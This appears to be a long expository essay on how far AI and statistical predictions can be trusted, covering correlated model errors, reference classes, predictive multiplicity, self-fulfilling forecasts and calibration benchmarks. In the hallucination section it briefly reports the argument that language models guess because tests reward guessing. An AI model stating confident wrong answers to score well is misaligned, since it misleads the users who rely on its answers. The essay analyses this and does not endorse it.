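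Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are right is

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 97.2%

If all three models always err on the same questions, the majority is right 90% of the time, and the second and third models add nothing. If each model is right 90% of the time but half of its errors come from questions that all three always get wrong, and the rest are independent, the majority is right about 94.2% of the time.

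Shared errors reduce the reliability of unanimous answers even more. If errors are independent, all three models are right on 72.9% of questions and all wrong on 0.1%, so one unanimous answer in 730 is wrong. If half the errors are shared, about one in 17 is wrong. The service would label unanimous answers "verified" in both cases.

Measurements show that language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, even though no public information links the two. It also found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors, so choosing more accurate models for the panel may make their agreement less informative.

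In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Low individual accuracy alone would not explain the vote's result, since a majority vote of 15 independent models, each right only 75% of the time, would be right about 98% of the time.

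Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models acting as judges of other systems' answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, which sounds low. But the usual formula for the number of independent votes that n correlated votes are worth gives

n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.21) = 10 / 2.89 ≈ 3.5

and Hossain and his co-authors reach the same figure. They found stronger dependence among the most accurate models, including models from different companies.

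*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) measured how often unanimous answers to medical questions are wrong by comparing eight candidate answers to each question. On three standard sets of questions, between 13.4% and 22.3% of the unanimous answers were wrong, and on a much harder set 79.0% were. When asked again with documents that contradicted the unanimous answer, the model changed only 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers, though it changed even fewer of the right ones (3.3% to 5.5%). Telling it to play devil's advocate, without any documents, changed none of the 746 answers.

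Voting can still work well. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a majority vote among independently trained models can pick out correct solutions better than programs trained to grade each step of the reasoning, as long as the models' errors are not strongly correlated. A service could check whether its own panel meets this condition by testing it on questions with known answers. If it then published, beside its "verified" label, how often the panel's unanimous answers were wrong, the label would be an honest statistical claim.

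### Settling disputes about the record

Cryptographic tools are most useful when people disagree about what an institution did. Suppose the woman with two part-time jobs suspects that the office scored her with an old version of its model, or that someone changed her recorded wages after she complained. Normally she would have to take the office's word. But if the office published a fingerprint of its approved model and a hash of her file on the day of the decision, and can prove which model produced her score, she or her lawyer can check both suspicions without access to the model's weights. The office can then no longer cite trade secrecy as a reason not to answer. Infobae reports that Anthropic has suggested two other uses. Outside evaluators could confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets, and regulators could require proof that a company serves only approved models.

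An institution can check samples of a calculation instead of proving every decision in full. *VeriLLM* (2025) proposes a scheme in which the provider commits to the intermediate results of each run, and checkers rerun the calculation at positions the provider could not predict. Anyone who finds a mismatch can challenge it, and the parties use a zero-knowledge proof only if they cannot settle the dispute otherwise. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also checks only samples. For a model with 7 billion parameters, committing to a run took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds. A sampled check gives weaker assurance, but it takes so little computation that an office can keep the necessary records for every claim, including the many that nobody will dispute.

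A valid proof can help a claimant even when the input was wrong. If a clerk entered her wages twice, the proof ties the office to the doubled figure, so the office cannot later claim it used the correct one. Her payslips are then enough to show the mistake. This works only if the office shows her the inputs as well as the proof, and commits to those inputs when it makes the decision. If it hashes her file only after she complains, the hash cannot rule out that someone changed the file before then.

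## Whether one person has a correct probability

Suppose a welfare office has proved which model it ran and that the inputs were correct, and the model gives a claimant a 30% probability of fraud. She can still ask whether 30% is the right figure for her. She either committed fraud or did not, and an investigation could only find one or the other. If no fact could make the figure correct, it is unclear what the office is claiming when it writes 30% in her file, or what she would have to show to prove it wrong.

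### One claimant in two groups

Suppose that 30% of flagged claimants with two jobs turn out to be fraudulent, but only 10% of flagged claimants who have never missed an appointment. The woman with two part-time jobs has never missed one, and the office has no data on people who belong to both groups. It can infer almost nothing about such people from the two rates, so averaging them to get 20% would be a guess. If each group has 100 members and five people belong to both, all five could be fraudulent, or none.

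Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. It does not always affect the decision. Both 10% and 30% fall between the office's thresholds for an inquiry (9.1%) and for stopping payment (66.7%). But if the threshold for an inquiry were 20%, whether she was investigated would depend on which group was chosen.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss an example of Bolinger's. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only person who is both a Scout and a Canadian. The probability that he sneaked in seems to be 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on the group. (The printed figures in fact clear him. Nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one payer must belong to both groups, and that can only be Alfred. The puzzle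 works if eleven people paid.)

Collecting more detail does not solve the problem. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid considers the risk that a man named Sam will die within a year. An insurer can look up the death rate among people of Sam's age and sex, then add smoking, diet and exercise. Each added detail makes the group smaller and more like Sam, until only Sam is left. The death rate in that group will be either 0% or 100%, and the insurer won't know which until the year is over.

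Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the main alternatives to defining probability as a frequency either have their own version of this difficulty or fail to explain why probabilities should guide anyone's decisions. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes a similar point about credences, or degrees of confidence. A caseworker who calls her 30% a degree of confidence still has to decide which facts about other people should determine it.

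### Testing the forecaster

Dawid also tries the opposite approach, starting with forecasts for individual cases and testing them against group outcomes. Suppose it rains every second day, and a forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain. She is calibrated over all days but badly wrong on odd-numbered days alone. A stricter test checks her calibration on every subset of days that someone could pick out using the information she had.

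If two forecasters use the same information and both pass all such tests, their forecasts must converge as the days go on. This is the closest statistics comes to a correct probability for a single case, but the result holds only in the long run, so a forecaster could change her figures for any finite number of days and still pass. No general method can guarantee forecasts that pass. The figures also depend on the information used, so someone who also has wind-speed readings should give different ones.

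Dawid concludes that a risk is always relative to some body of information. He writes of objective individual risks that "there are no such things!" He would still use probabilities for individuals, such as a prisoner seeking parole, if the forecaster's figures had passed tests on many other cases. He suggests that a law could specify which characteristics to take into account, and that a prisoner could appeal on the ground that the forecast left out something relevant about him.

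The question of whether one person has a correct probability also arises for past events. Whether a claimant hid income last year is already settled, but 30% can still be a reasonable figure for an official who has seen only part of the evidence. Véliz's claim that predictions are not facts, by contrast, depends on whether the future is open.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two models trained on the same data can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about many people. Computer scientists call this predictive multiplicity. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, illustrate it with 100 cases and two yes-or-no features. Here is their example recast as a bank's past borrowers:

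| Self-employed | Rents | Borrowers | Defaulted | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 25 | 0 | Repay | Repay | Repay | Default |
| No | Yes | 25 | 25 | Default | Default | Repay | Default |
| Yes | No | 25 | 25 | Default | Repay | Default | Default |
| Yes | Yes | 25 | 0 | Default | Repay | Repay | Repay |

Each model is right about 75 borrowers, and no other linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and applies a threshold, can do better. Yet any two of the models disagree about 50 borrowers, and no borrower gets the same answer from all of them.

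Marx and colleagues define ambiguity as the share of people whose label would change under at least one competing model. They define discrepancy as the largest share whose labels would change if the institution replaced its model with a single competitor. In the example, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy is 50%.

Marx and colleagues then measured ambiguity and discrepancy in eight datasets from American studies of reoffending and failure to appear in court. They counted a model as a competitor if its error rate was at most one percentage point above the best linear classifier's. Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In a dataset of 5,380 people from the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, with rearrest as the outcome to predict, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. These figures describe classifiers that they fitted themselves, not the COMPAS program. In a related dataset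 on violent crime, 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people could get conflicting predictions.

These are worst-case figures. To find out whether a person's label could change, the software searches for a classifier that changes it, which may be one that no developer would have chosen. When Marx and colleagues instead fitted 1,100 models to the ProPublica data with a standard tool, ambiguity fell to 10% and discrepancy to 7%. Even the best classifier was wrong about a third of the time, which allows a lot of disagreement, because the upper limit on discrepancy is twice the best model's error rate plus the allowed difference.

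Better models therefore have less room to disagree, but a limit on the share of all cases can be misleading when the outcome is rare. A program that flagged nobody would be more accurate than the welfare office's model. Judged by accuracy alone, it therefore counts as a competitor, and it would reverse all 585 flags. (Marx and colleagues avoided this difficulty by balancing the two outcomes in their data.)

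A. Feder Cooper and colleagues measured more typical disagreement in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2024). They retrained models on random resamples of the same data and checked how often two of the resulting models gave a person the same label. Nearly all the models agreed about some people but split about evenly on others, whose labels therefore depended on which records happened to be in the training sample. This is stronger evidence of arbitrariness than one specially constructed rival model.

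Replacing labels with probabilities reduces disagreements that arise only because a score falls just above or below a threshold, but other disagreements remain. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) therefore counts the people whose estimated risk changes by at least a chosen amount. The same difficulty arises in medicine, where the cardiologist Ralph Stern points out in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) that valid methods using different risk factors can give the same patient very different risks.

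### Calibration in many groups at once

A model can be calibrated overall but wrong about a subgroup. Suppose it gives 1,000 claimants a 20% probability of fraud, and 200 of them are fraudulent. If 200 of the claimants work nights and 70 of those are fraudulent, the fraud rate is 35% for night workers and about 16% for everyone else.

In 2018, Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups. Their method looks for a group where the average prediction differs from the actual rate, and shifts the predictions for that group. Raising the night workers' probability by 15 points lowers the Brier score, the average squared error, by

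0.2 × 0.15² = 0.0045

Every such correction lowers the score, which can never fall below zero, so the process has to end.

This gives the office a better model but does not determine the probability for the woman with two jobs. A multicalibrated model's predictions would average about 30% over flagged claimants with two jobs and about 10% over those who have never missed an appointment. If each group has 100 members, changing her probability from 5% to 95% would move each average by less than one percentage point.

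Rates observed in small groups are also unreliable. O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, compare a group of three people with a group of 100, neither of which has any positive cases. If every underlying rate was equally likely beforehand, the best estimate after K positive cases among N people is (K + 1) / (N + 2), which gives 20% for the first group and about 1% for the second. In a widely used census dataset, they found that 37% of non-white people but only 9% of white people belonged to groups of at most 25 people with identical records. The data therefore support less precise predictions for many members of minorities.

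A classifier can also fail when the group is large. O'Neill and Costello describe 100 people with identical records, exactly half of whom have a given trait. A probability of 50% fits this evidence well, but either label would be wrong for 50 people. O'Neill and Costello would have the classifier give neither label.

### Outcomes nobody can tell apart

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, ask whether outcomes simulated from a model's predictions can be distinguished from real ones. In their example, a medical board audits a program that predicts five-year survival. The board receives patients' files with either the real outcomes or outcomes drawn at random according to the program's predictions. In the simulated version, a patient with a 30% prediction has a 30% chance of being listed as a survivor. The program passes if no test from an agreed set lets the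 board tell real outcomes from simulated ones much better than chance.

There are four versions of the audit, depending on what the board may see:

1. The files and outcomes only.
2. The program's prediction for each patient in the files as well.
3. Its predictions for any other patient the board asks about.
4. Its code.

Passing the second version is roughly equivalent to being multicalibrated. The third and fourth are harder to pass, and under plausible assumptions they can require much larger programs. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of the risk tools used in courts should be able to run their own cases through the program, because they cannot apply the stricter tests with past predictions alone.

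A program that passes may still be far from the truth about each patient. Suppose half the patients were certain to survive and half were certain to die, but no feasible test could distinguish them beforehand. A program that gave everyone a 50% chance of survival would pass, and the board would have no evidence against the figure, even though every patient's real chance was 0 or 1.

### Using disagreement to improve a model

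When two models disagree about many people, at least one of them must be wrong about a group large enough to check. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, turn this into a procedure:

1. Find everyone for whom the two models' probabilities differ by more than a chosen amount.
2. Divide these people into those to whom the first model gives the higher probability and those to whom the second does.
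3. Take a large enough group of the two and compare its actual rate with each model's average prediction. The averages differ, so they cannot both be right.
4. Shift the predictions of a model that is wrong until its average matches the actual rate.
5. Repeat until the models rarely disagree.

Models A and B in the bank example disagree about the 50 self-employed borrowers. Read as probabilities, A's predictions give each of them a 100% chance of default, and B's give each a 0% chance. Since 25 of them defaulted, both models are wrong. Changing both models' predictions for these borrowers to 50% makes the models agree about everyone and cuts each Brier score from 0.25 to 0.125.

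But the agreed model is still not the best available. Roth and colleagues say that their procedure guarantees agreement, "not truth". Self-employed renters never default and self-employed homeowners always do, while the agreed model gives both groups a 50% chance of default. Comparing A and B could not reveal this because neither model distinguishes between the two groups. Model C does, so comparing the agreed model with C would allow a further improvement.

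Their result does not contradict the measurements of Marx and colleagues, who considered only linear classifiers, because the reconciled model may be of a different type from the two original models. The procedure needs extra data. Roth and Tolbert estimate that bringing two fairly accurate models within five points of each other for 95% of people takes about 800 rounds and at most 34,000 records, though the calculation leaves out constant factors. The number of records needed does not grow with the amount of information the office holds about each person.

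Near agreement about probabilities may not be enough for an institution that acts on them. If one model gives 49% and another 51%, their estimates are close but fall on opposite sides of a 50% threshold. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes an extension by Du and colleagues that also makes the models agree on the best action for each person.

Some people's predictions will remain in dispute. Roth and colleagues imagine a man named Kasey who belongs to this last 1%, and they admit that they can say nothing about his true probability. Since there are few people like him, they suggest that an institution could send such cases to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction favours him. This is sensible and would treat Kasey better, but it would not give him a correct probability. The other 99% do not have one either, since two models can agree on a figure that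 better information would change.

### Predictions that change their own outcomes

All these procedures compare predictions with what happened, but a prediction can affect what happens. Suppose a bank charges higher interest to applicants it considers risky, and the extra cost makes them more likely to default. If the actual default rate is 10% plus half of the predicted rate, a prediction of 10% leads to a rate of 15%. Retraining on that result gives a prediction of 15%, which leads to a rate of 17.5%. With further retraining, both figures approach 20%, where the predicted and actual rates are equal.

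Juan Perdomo and colleagues call such a model stable in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if outcomes respond weakly enough to predictions and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. A stable model may still be less accurate than another model when each is judged on the outcomes it produces.

More than one prediction can also be stable for the same people. Suppose a group of applicants would default 10% of the time at a low interest rate and 40% at a high one. A bank that predicts 10% and therefore charges the low rate will be right, as will a bank that predicts 40% and charges the high rate. The method of Roth and colleagues cannot settle this disagreement, because it assumes that both models are tested against the same outcomes. An applicant's probability of default makes sense only for a specified interest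 rate.

A prediction can even seem more accurate because acting on it does harm. Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues show how in *When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2025), using the example of radiotherapy for cancer. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, but they may also benefit most from treatment. Suppose a hospital has treated everyone, then adopts a model that predicts survival and stops treating patients whose predicted chance is below 50%. With invented figures:

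| Tumour | Patients | Predicted survival | Survivors when all are treated | Survivors once the model is in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 100 | 70% | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing | 100 | 40% | 40 | 10 |

Thirty more patients die, yet the model now appears better at ranking patients. The chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen non-survivor rises from 65% to 81%, counting ties as half.

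A calibration check would show a change, because the model predicted 40% survival and only 10% of patients survived. But if the hospital retrains the model on the new outcomes, the model will predict 10% and be calibrated again, and doctors will have even more reason to withhold treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, its use has not changed the outcomes it predicts, and so has not helped patients in that respect. To find out whether a model helps, a hospital has to compare patients whose doctors use it with similar patients whose doctors do not, ideally in a randomised trial.

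When a bank refuses a loan, it cannot observe whether the applicant would have repaid. Suppose it lends to 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them default. If it had lent to everyone, the default rate could have been anything from 3% (if all 400 refused applicants would have repaid) to 43% (if none would). The bank cannot use its own records to test which of two models is more accurate if they disagree only about those 400. It could lend to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, which would cost money but let it estimate the default rate among them. It still would not know whether any particular person outside the sample would have repaid.

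### Which views this helps

These findings are a problem for Chiao's suggestion that applicants could earn a loan by being a low risk. Holm's argument requires a merit property to be a feature of the person, such as having a job. Being a low risk is not such a feature if the risk depends on the information the bank uses and the interest it charges. But Holm's opponents can reply that individualised evidence has a reference-class problem too. An eyewitness may be right 95% of the time overall but only 70% at night, and a court has to decide which figure applies.

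Reliabilists must similarly choose which cases a system's reliability should cover. Predictive multiplicity adds another difficulty. If models A and B are equally reliable but disagree about a borrower, an official who uses A may be justified in believing that he will default, while a colleague who uses B may be justified in believing that he will repay. A reliabilist can accept this, since people with different evidence often have justified beliefs that conflict. But once the officials know about both models, neither can rely on her own model's record to dismiss the other model's prediction.

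Decision theorists are less affected if a person has no uniquely correct probability, because they need only a reasonable credence. But they need more than one probability when acting on a prediction changes the outcome. For example, a hospital deciding whom to treat needs each patient's chance of survival with treatment and without it, and a model that predicts survival under current practice provides only one of these.

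The best-supported view is that people should be able to contest a model's outputs. Someone refused a loan cannot prove that his true risk is 10%, but he could argue that an equally accurate model would have accepted him, or that the bank has never tested its predictions on people it refuses. To make either argument, he would need to know which other models the bank considered and whose repayments it has observed.

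## How often stated confidence matches the truth

A system's stated probabilities can be checked against outcomes over many cases, although nobody can check whether 30% was the right figure for one claimant. Researchers have run such checks on chatbots, forecasting programs, hospital software and a model of proteins. Some systems did as well as skilled people, and at least one would have done better if it had stated the same probability every time.

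*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) gives three conditions under which the score from such a test is a good estimate of a model's average error on new cases: the model wasn't trained on the test cases, the test cases and new cases are random draws from the same population, and there are enough test cases. A hospital whose patients differ from the test patients therefore needs further evidence before it relies on the score. Even if all three conditions hold, the score doesn't show which patients the model is wrong about.

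### Asking a chatbot how sure it is

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three times each, and asked for a probability with every answer. The questions covered calculations, physical puzzles, the exact wording of well-known books, and "unknowable" facts such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The questions were new and private, so no model could have seen them in training, although the books themselves may have been in the training data. A human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute for each. These are some of the results:

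| | Right answers | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
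| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues calculated the calibration error by sorting answers into ten bands of stated confidence and averaging the gaps between that confidence and the share of right answers. The last column, added here, gives the score a model would get by stating the same figure for every answer, such as 76% for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus did much better than this, so its stated confidence helps a user tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have done equally well by stating 69% every time, and Flash-Lite would have done far better by stating 55%.

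Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. This doesn't prove that they are poorly calibrated, though ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat it as a sign that they are. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% is perfectly calibrated overall, yet it scores 0.21. The five models' calibration errors, which range from 0.124 to 0.344, are better evidence of poor calibration.

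Small differences in the table mean little because the test had only 200 questions, and the choice of questions could shift an accuracy of 76% by about six points either way. The test also scored each refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, and most refusals were over quoting copyrighted books. On the unknowable questions, the better models gave about 25% confidence but were right more often than that, which suggests that the wording hinted at some answers.

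Models small enough to run on a laptop can be much worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters trained to follow instructions state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

### Confidence inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's token probabilities can measure its confidence without asking the model to state it. In a multiple-choice test, the answer is a single letter, so the probability of that token is close to the model's probability for the answer. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was almost perfectly calibrated after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Its calibration error on a set of exam questions was 0.007. After further training, which included learning from people's ratings of its answers, the error was 0.074.

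GPT-4 is an old model, so its result doesn't show how much later training distorts the token probabilities of current models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite a 2024 study that also found distortion, but they couldn't test for it because companies often don't release their models' token probabilities. The effect on confidence stated in words is less clear. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a 2023 study in which models trained on human ratings were sometimes better calibrated in words than in their token probabilities, though they were still overconfident when simply asked how confident they were.

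There is evidence that models have better information about their own accuracy than their stated confidence reflects. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, which can be pictured as arrows in a space with many dimensions. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one direction in this space that tracks how likely an answer is to be right and another that tracks the confidence the model will state. The two are almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (it would be 1 if they were the same), so the stated confidence depends little on the better estimate. Reading that estimate and adjusting the model's internal numbers so that the stated confidence matched it reduced the calibration error considerably. A welfare office that rents a chatbot over the internet usually can't do this, because the provider keeps those internal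 numbers private.

### What a hallucination rate counts

AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 factual questions and does not let models search for the answers. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*. The hallucination rate was 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

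bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026) explains that the 86% rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions GPT-5.5 did not get right, including those it declined or answered only in part. Out of 100 questions, the model would get 57 right and 0.86 × 43 ≈ 37 wrong, not 86, and would decline or partly answer the other six.

A model with a higher hallucination rate can therefore give fewer wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and the other five wrongly, which makes its hallucination rate 100%. A second model answers 20 correctly, declines 40 and gets 40 wrong. Its rate is only 50%, but it gives eight times as many wrong answers. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining, counting only the questions it doesn't answer correctly, so users also need its accuracy to work out how often it will give them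 a wrong answer.

*Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a post on the personal blog arrowtsx.dev, quotes figures from the same test in June, ranging from 28% for GLM-5.2 to 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, both Chinese models, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 48%. Such wide differences suggest that developers have considerable control over how often their models guess. That fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that models guess because tests reward it, though the differences could have other causes.

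More reasoning does not always make a model more cautious. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5 had a better Brier score at standard effort (0.117) than at low effort (0.141). But the result was different on BullshitBench, which asks 100 plausible-sounding questions that make no sense, such as how switching from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 objected to about 45% of these questions, while GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computation per answer, objected to about 35%. Extra reasoning may help a model answer sensible questions but also make it more likely to answer nonsensical ones.

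### Forecasts against people

AI systems do better at forecasting public events, where they now roughly match skilled people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. ForecastBench, the institute's own test, draws some questions from statistical series, such as share prices, and others from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

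"Statistically indistinguishable" is weaker than "equal", because the test could easily miss a small real difference. For the top system, from the company Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear 41% of the time if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The superforecasters also made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this comparison with a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the matter, but the institute acknowledges the weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

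For the market questions, the forecasting systems were given the current market price, which is itself a forecast. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The copier line* that 442 of the 527 systems tested by August would have scored better on those questions by copying that price, and that none reliably beat it.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, made a more direct comparison by giving people and AI systems the same questions at the same time. Between January and April 2026, ten professional forecasters answered 99 questions, and Metaculus compared their combined forecasts with those of a team of the best bots. On a scale where zero means equal performance, the bots averaged −1.25 points per question, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025, they had averaged −20.03. The professionals still did better on 64% of the questions, and nine of the ten finished ahead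 of every individual bot.

On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The newspaper cautions that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and that the contest covered only four months. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that such tournaments are closer to exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests.

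These results come from live questions, which matters because a model asked about a past event may already have seen the outcome. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), written before the spring result, gives this as its reason for doubting earlier claims of parity. It also reports that Platt scaling, which uses past results to fit a formula for correcting future forecasts, could improve the bots' probabilities from early 2025. If past forecasts were too extreme, for example, the formula might halve the logarithm of the odds, turning 9 to 1 (90%) into 3 to 1 (75%). The correction lowered the bots' average Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016.

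There is therefore strong evidence that AI systems can forecast accurately, at least for public events over a few months. Banks and welfare offices have a different task. Metaculus eventually learns the answers to nearly all its questions, but a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Institutions also need to know what will happen if they take a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier.

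### A sepsis model outside the company's tests

Researchers usually judge medical models by their AUC, which measures how often a sick patient gets a higher score than a healthy one. Suppose two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.6 and two healthy ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The sick patient scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, so the AUC is 0.75. A model that orders patients at random gets 0.5 on average.

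The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration. Dividing all four scores by ten would leave the AUC at 0.75 but change one patient's stated risk from 90% to 9%.

Epic, which makes patient-record software used by many hospitals, supplies a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 and poor calibration. At the threshold they examined, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%. About 12% of the alerts were correct.

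Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. A different threshold would change how many alerts the model raises but not its AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

A later study at the same university suggests that even 0.63 may overstate how well the model predicts sepsis. Hospital records show what doctors have already ordered, so a model can seem to predict sepsis when it is partly relying on signs that a doctor already suspects it. In 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues counted only the scores calculated before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a common test when doctors suspect a serious infection. On those scores, the model ranked patients about as well as chance. The earlier test had included many scores from after doctors became suspicious, when an alert is less useful.

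### One tumour detector, two hospitals

The Michigan studies can't show how much of the fall came from the change of hospital, since Epic and its critics also defined sepsis differently. Pizzochero and Ratti ran an experiment that better isolates the effect of changing hospitals. They trained a network to find breast cancer metastases in images of lymph node tissue from one Dutch hospital, then tested it on new slides from that hospital and on 34,904 image patches from another, which prepares and stains its slides differently. Over five training runs, the average AUC was 0.98 at the first hospital and 0.94 at the second.

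The fall of 0.04 means that the network ranked about 6 in 100 pairs of patches in the wrong order, up from 2. The test used equal numbers of patches with and without metastases. If few patches contained metastases, just as few benefit claims are fraudulent, most of the network's alarms could be false even at the same AUC.

Pizzochero and Ratti use the experiment to ask whether such outputs deserve the credit that scientists give to successful predictions. Philosophers say that a theory accommodates evidence it was built to fit and predicts evidence it was not built to fit. General relativity impressed people by predicting that the sun would bend starlight, and would have impressed them less if Einstein had adjusted it to match the measurements. Their argument about networks runs as follows:

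1. Training selects a network because it fits patterns in the training images, not because of any single image.
2. A new image from the same hospital has the same patterns, so a correct label for it is an accommodation, even though the network has never seen that image.
3. An image from the second hospital shares the patterns of metastases but not those of the staining, so a correct label is partly accommodation and partly prediction.
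4. If an image shared no patterns with the training images, a correct label would be luck.

The researchers estimate where an output falls between accommodation and prediction by measuring how far an image lies from the most similar training images in the network's internal representation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median distance to the ten nearest training images was 0.11 for correctly labelled patches from the second hospital and 0.19 for incorrectly labelled ones. The researchers conclude that most successful outputs of machine-learning models are closer to accommodation than to prediction. They also found similarly low distances for a large protein model.

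The conclusion depends partly on how one reads the scale. Pizzochero and Ratti say it is meant only for comparisons, so a distance of 0.11 doesn't show that an output is 89% accommodation. But the link between distance and error is useful whatever one calls the outputs. Unlike an AUC, a distance applies to a single image, so a pathologist could use it to spot a label that may be wrong. It would be an imperfect guide, because half the wrong labels had distances of 0.19 or less, and so did most of the right ones.

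The experiment also supports testing a model at a second hospital before trusting it. A network that had learned the first hospital's staining instead of the signs of cancer could do as well on that hospital's slides. The tested network's success at the second hospital is evidence that it learned something about metastases, though it would still need testing at a third hospital with different stains.

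### AlphaFold's confidence scores

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, scores its confidence in each part of a structure from 0 to 100. The score estimates how closely that part's immediate surroundings will match an experimental structure, with 100 being a perfect match, so a score of 90 does not mean a 90% probability of being right. DeepMind calls scores above 90 "very high" confidence.

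The title of a 2023 paper by Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues calls AlphaFold's predictions "valuable hypotheses". Scientists often find a protein's shape by firing X-rays at a crystal of it to map its electrons, then fitting a structure to the map. Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's structures with 102 such maps, all made without reference to the published structures so that earlier scientists' choices would not affect the comparison. On average, AlphaFold's structures had a correlation of 0.56 with the maps, against 0.86 for the published structures.

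Many of AlphaFold's predicted structures closely matched the experimental maps. In others, whole sections were distorted or turned the wrong way, even where its stated confidence was very high. Errors in these very-high-confidence parts were typically about twice as large as in good experimental structures, and roughly a tenth of the parts had substantial errors.

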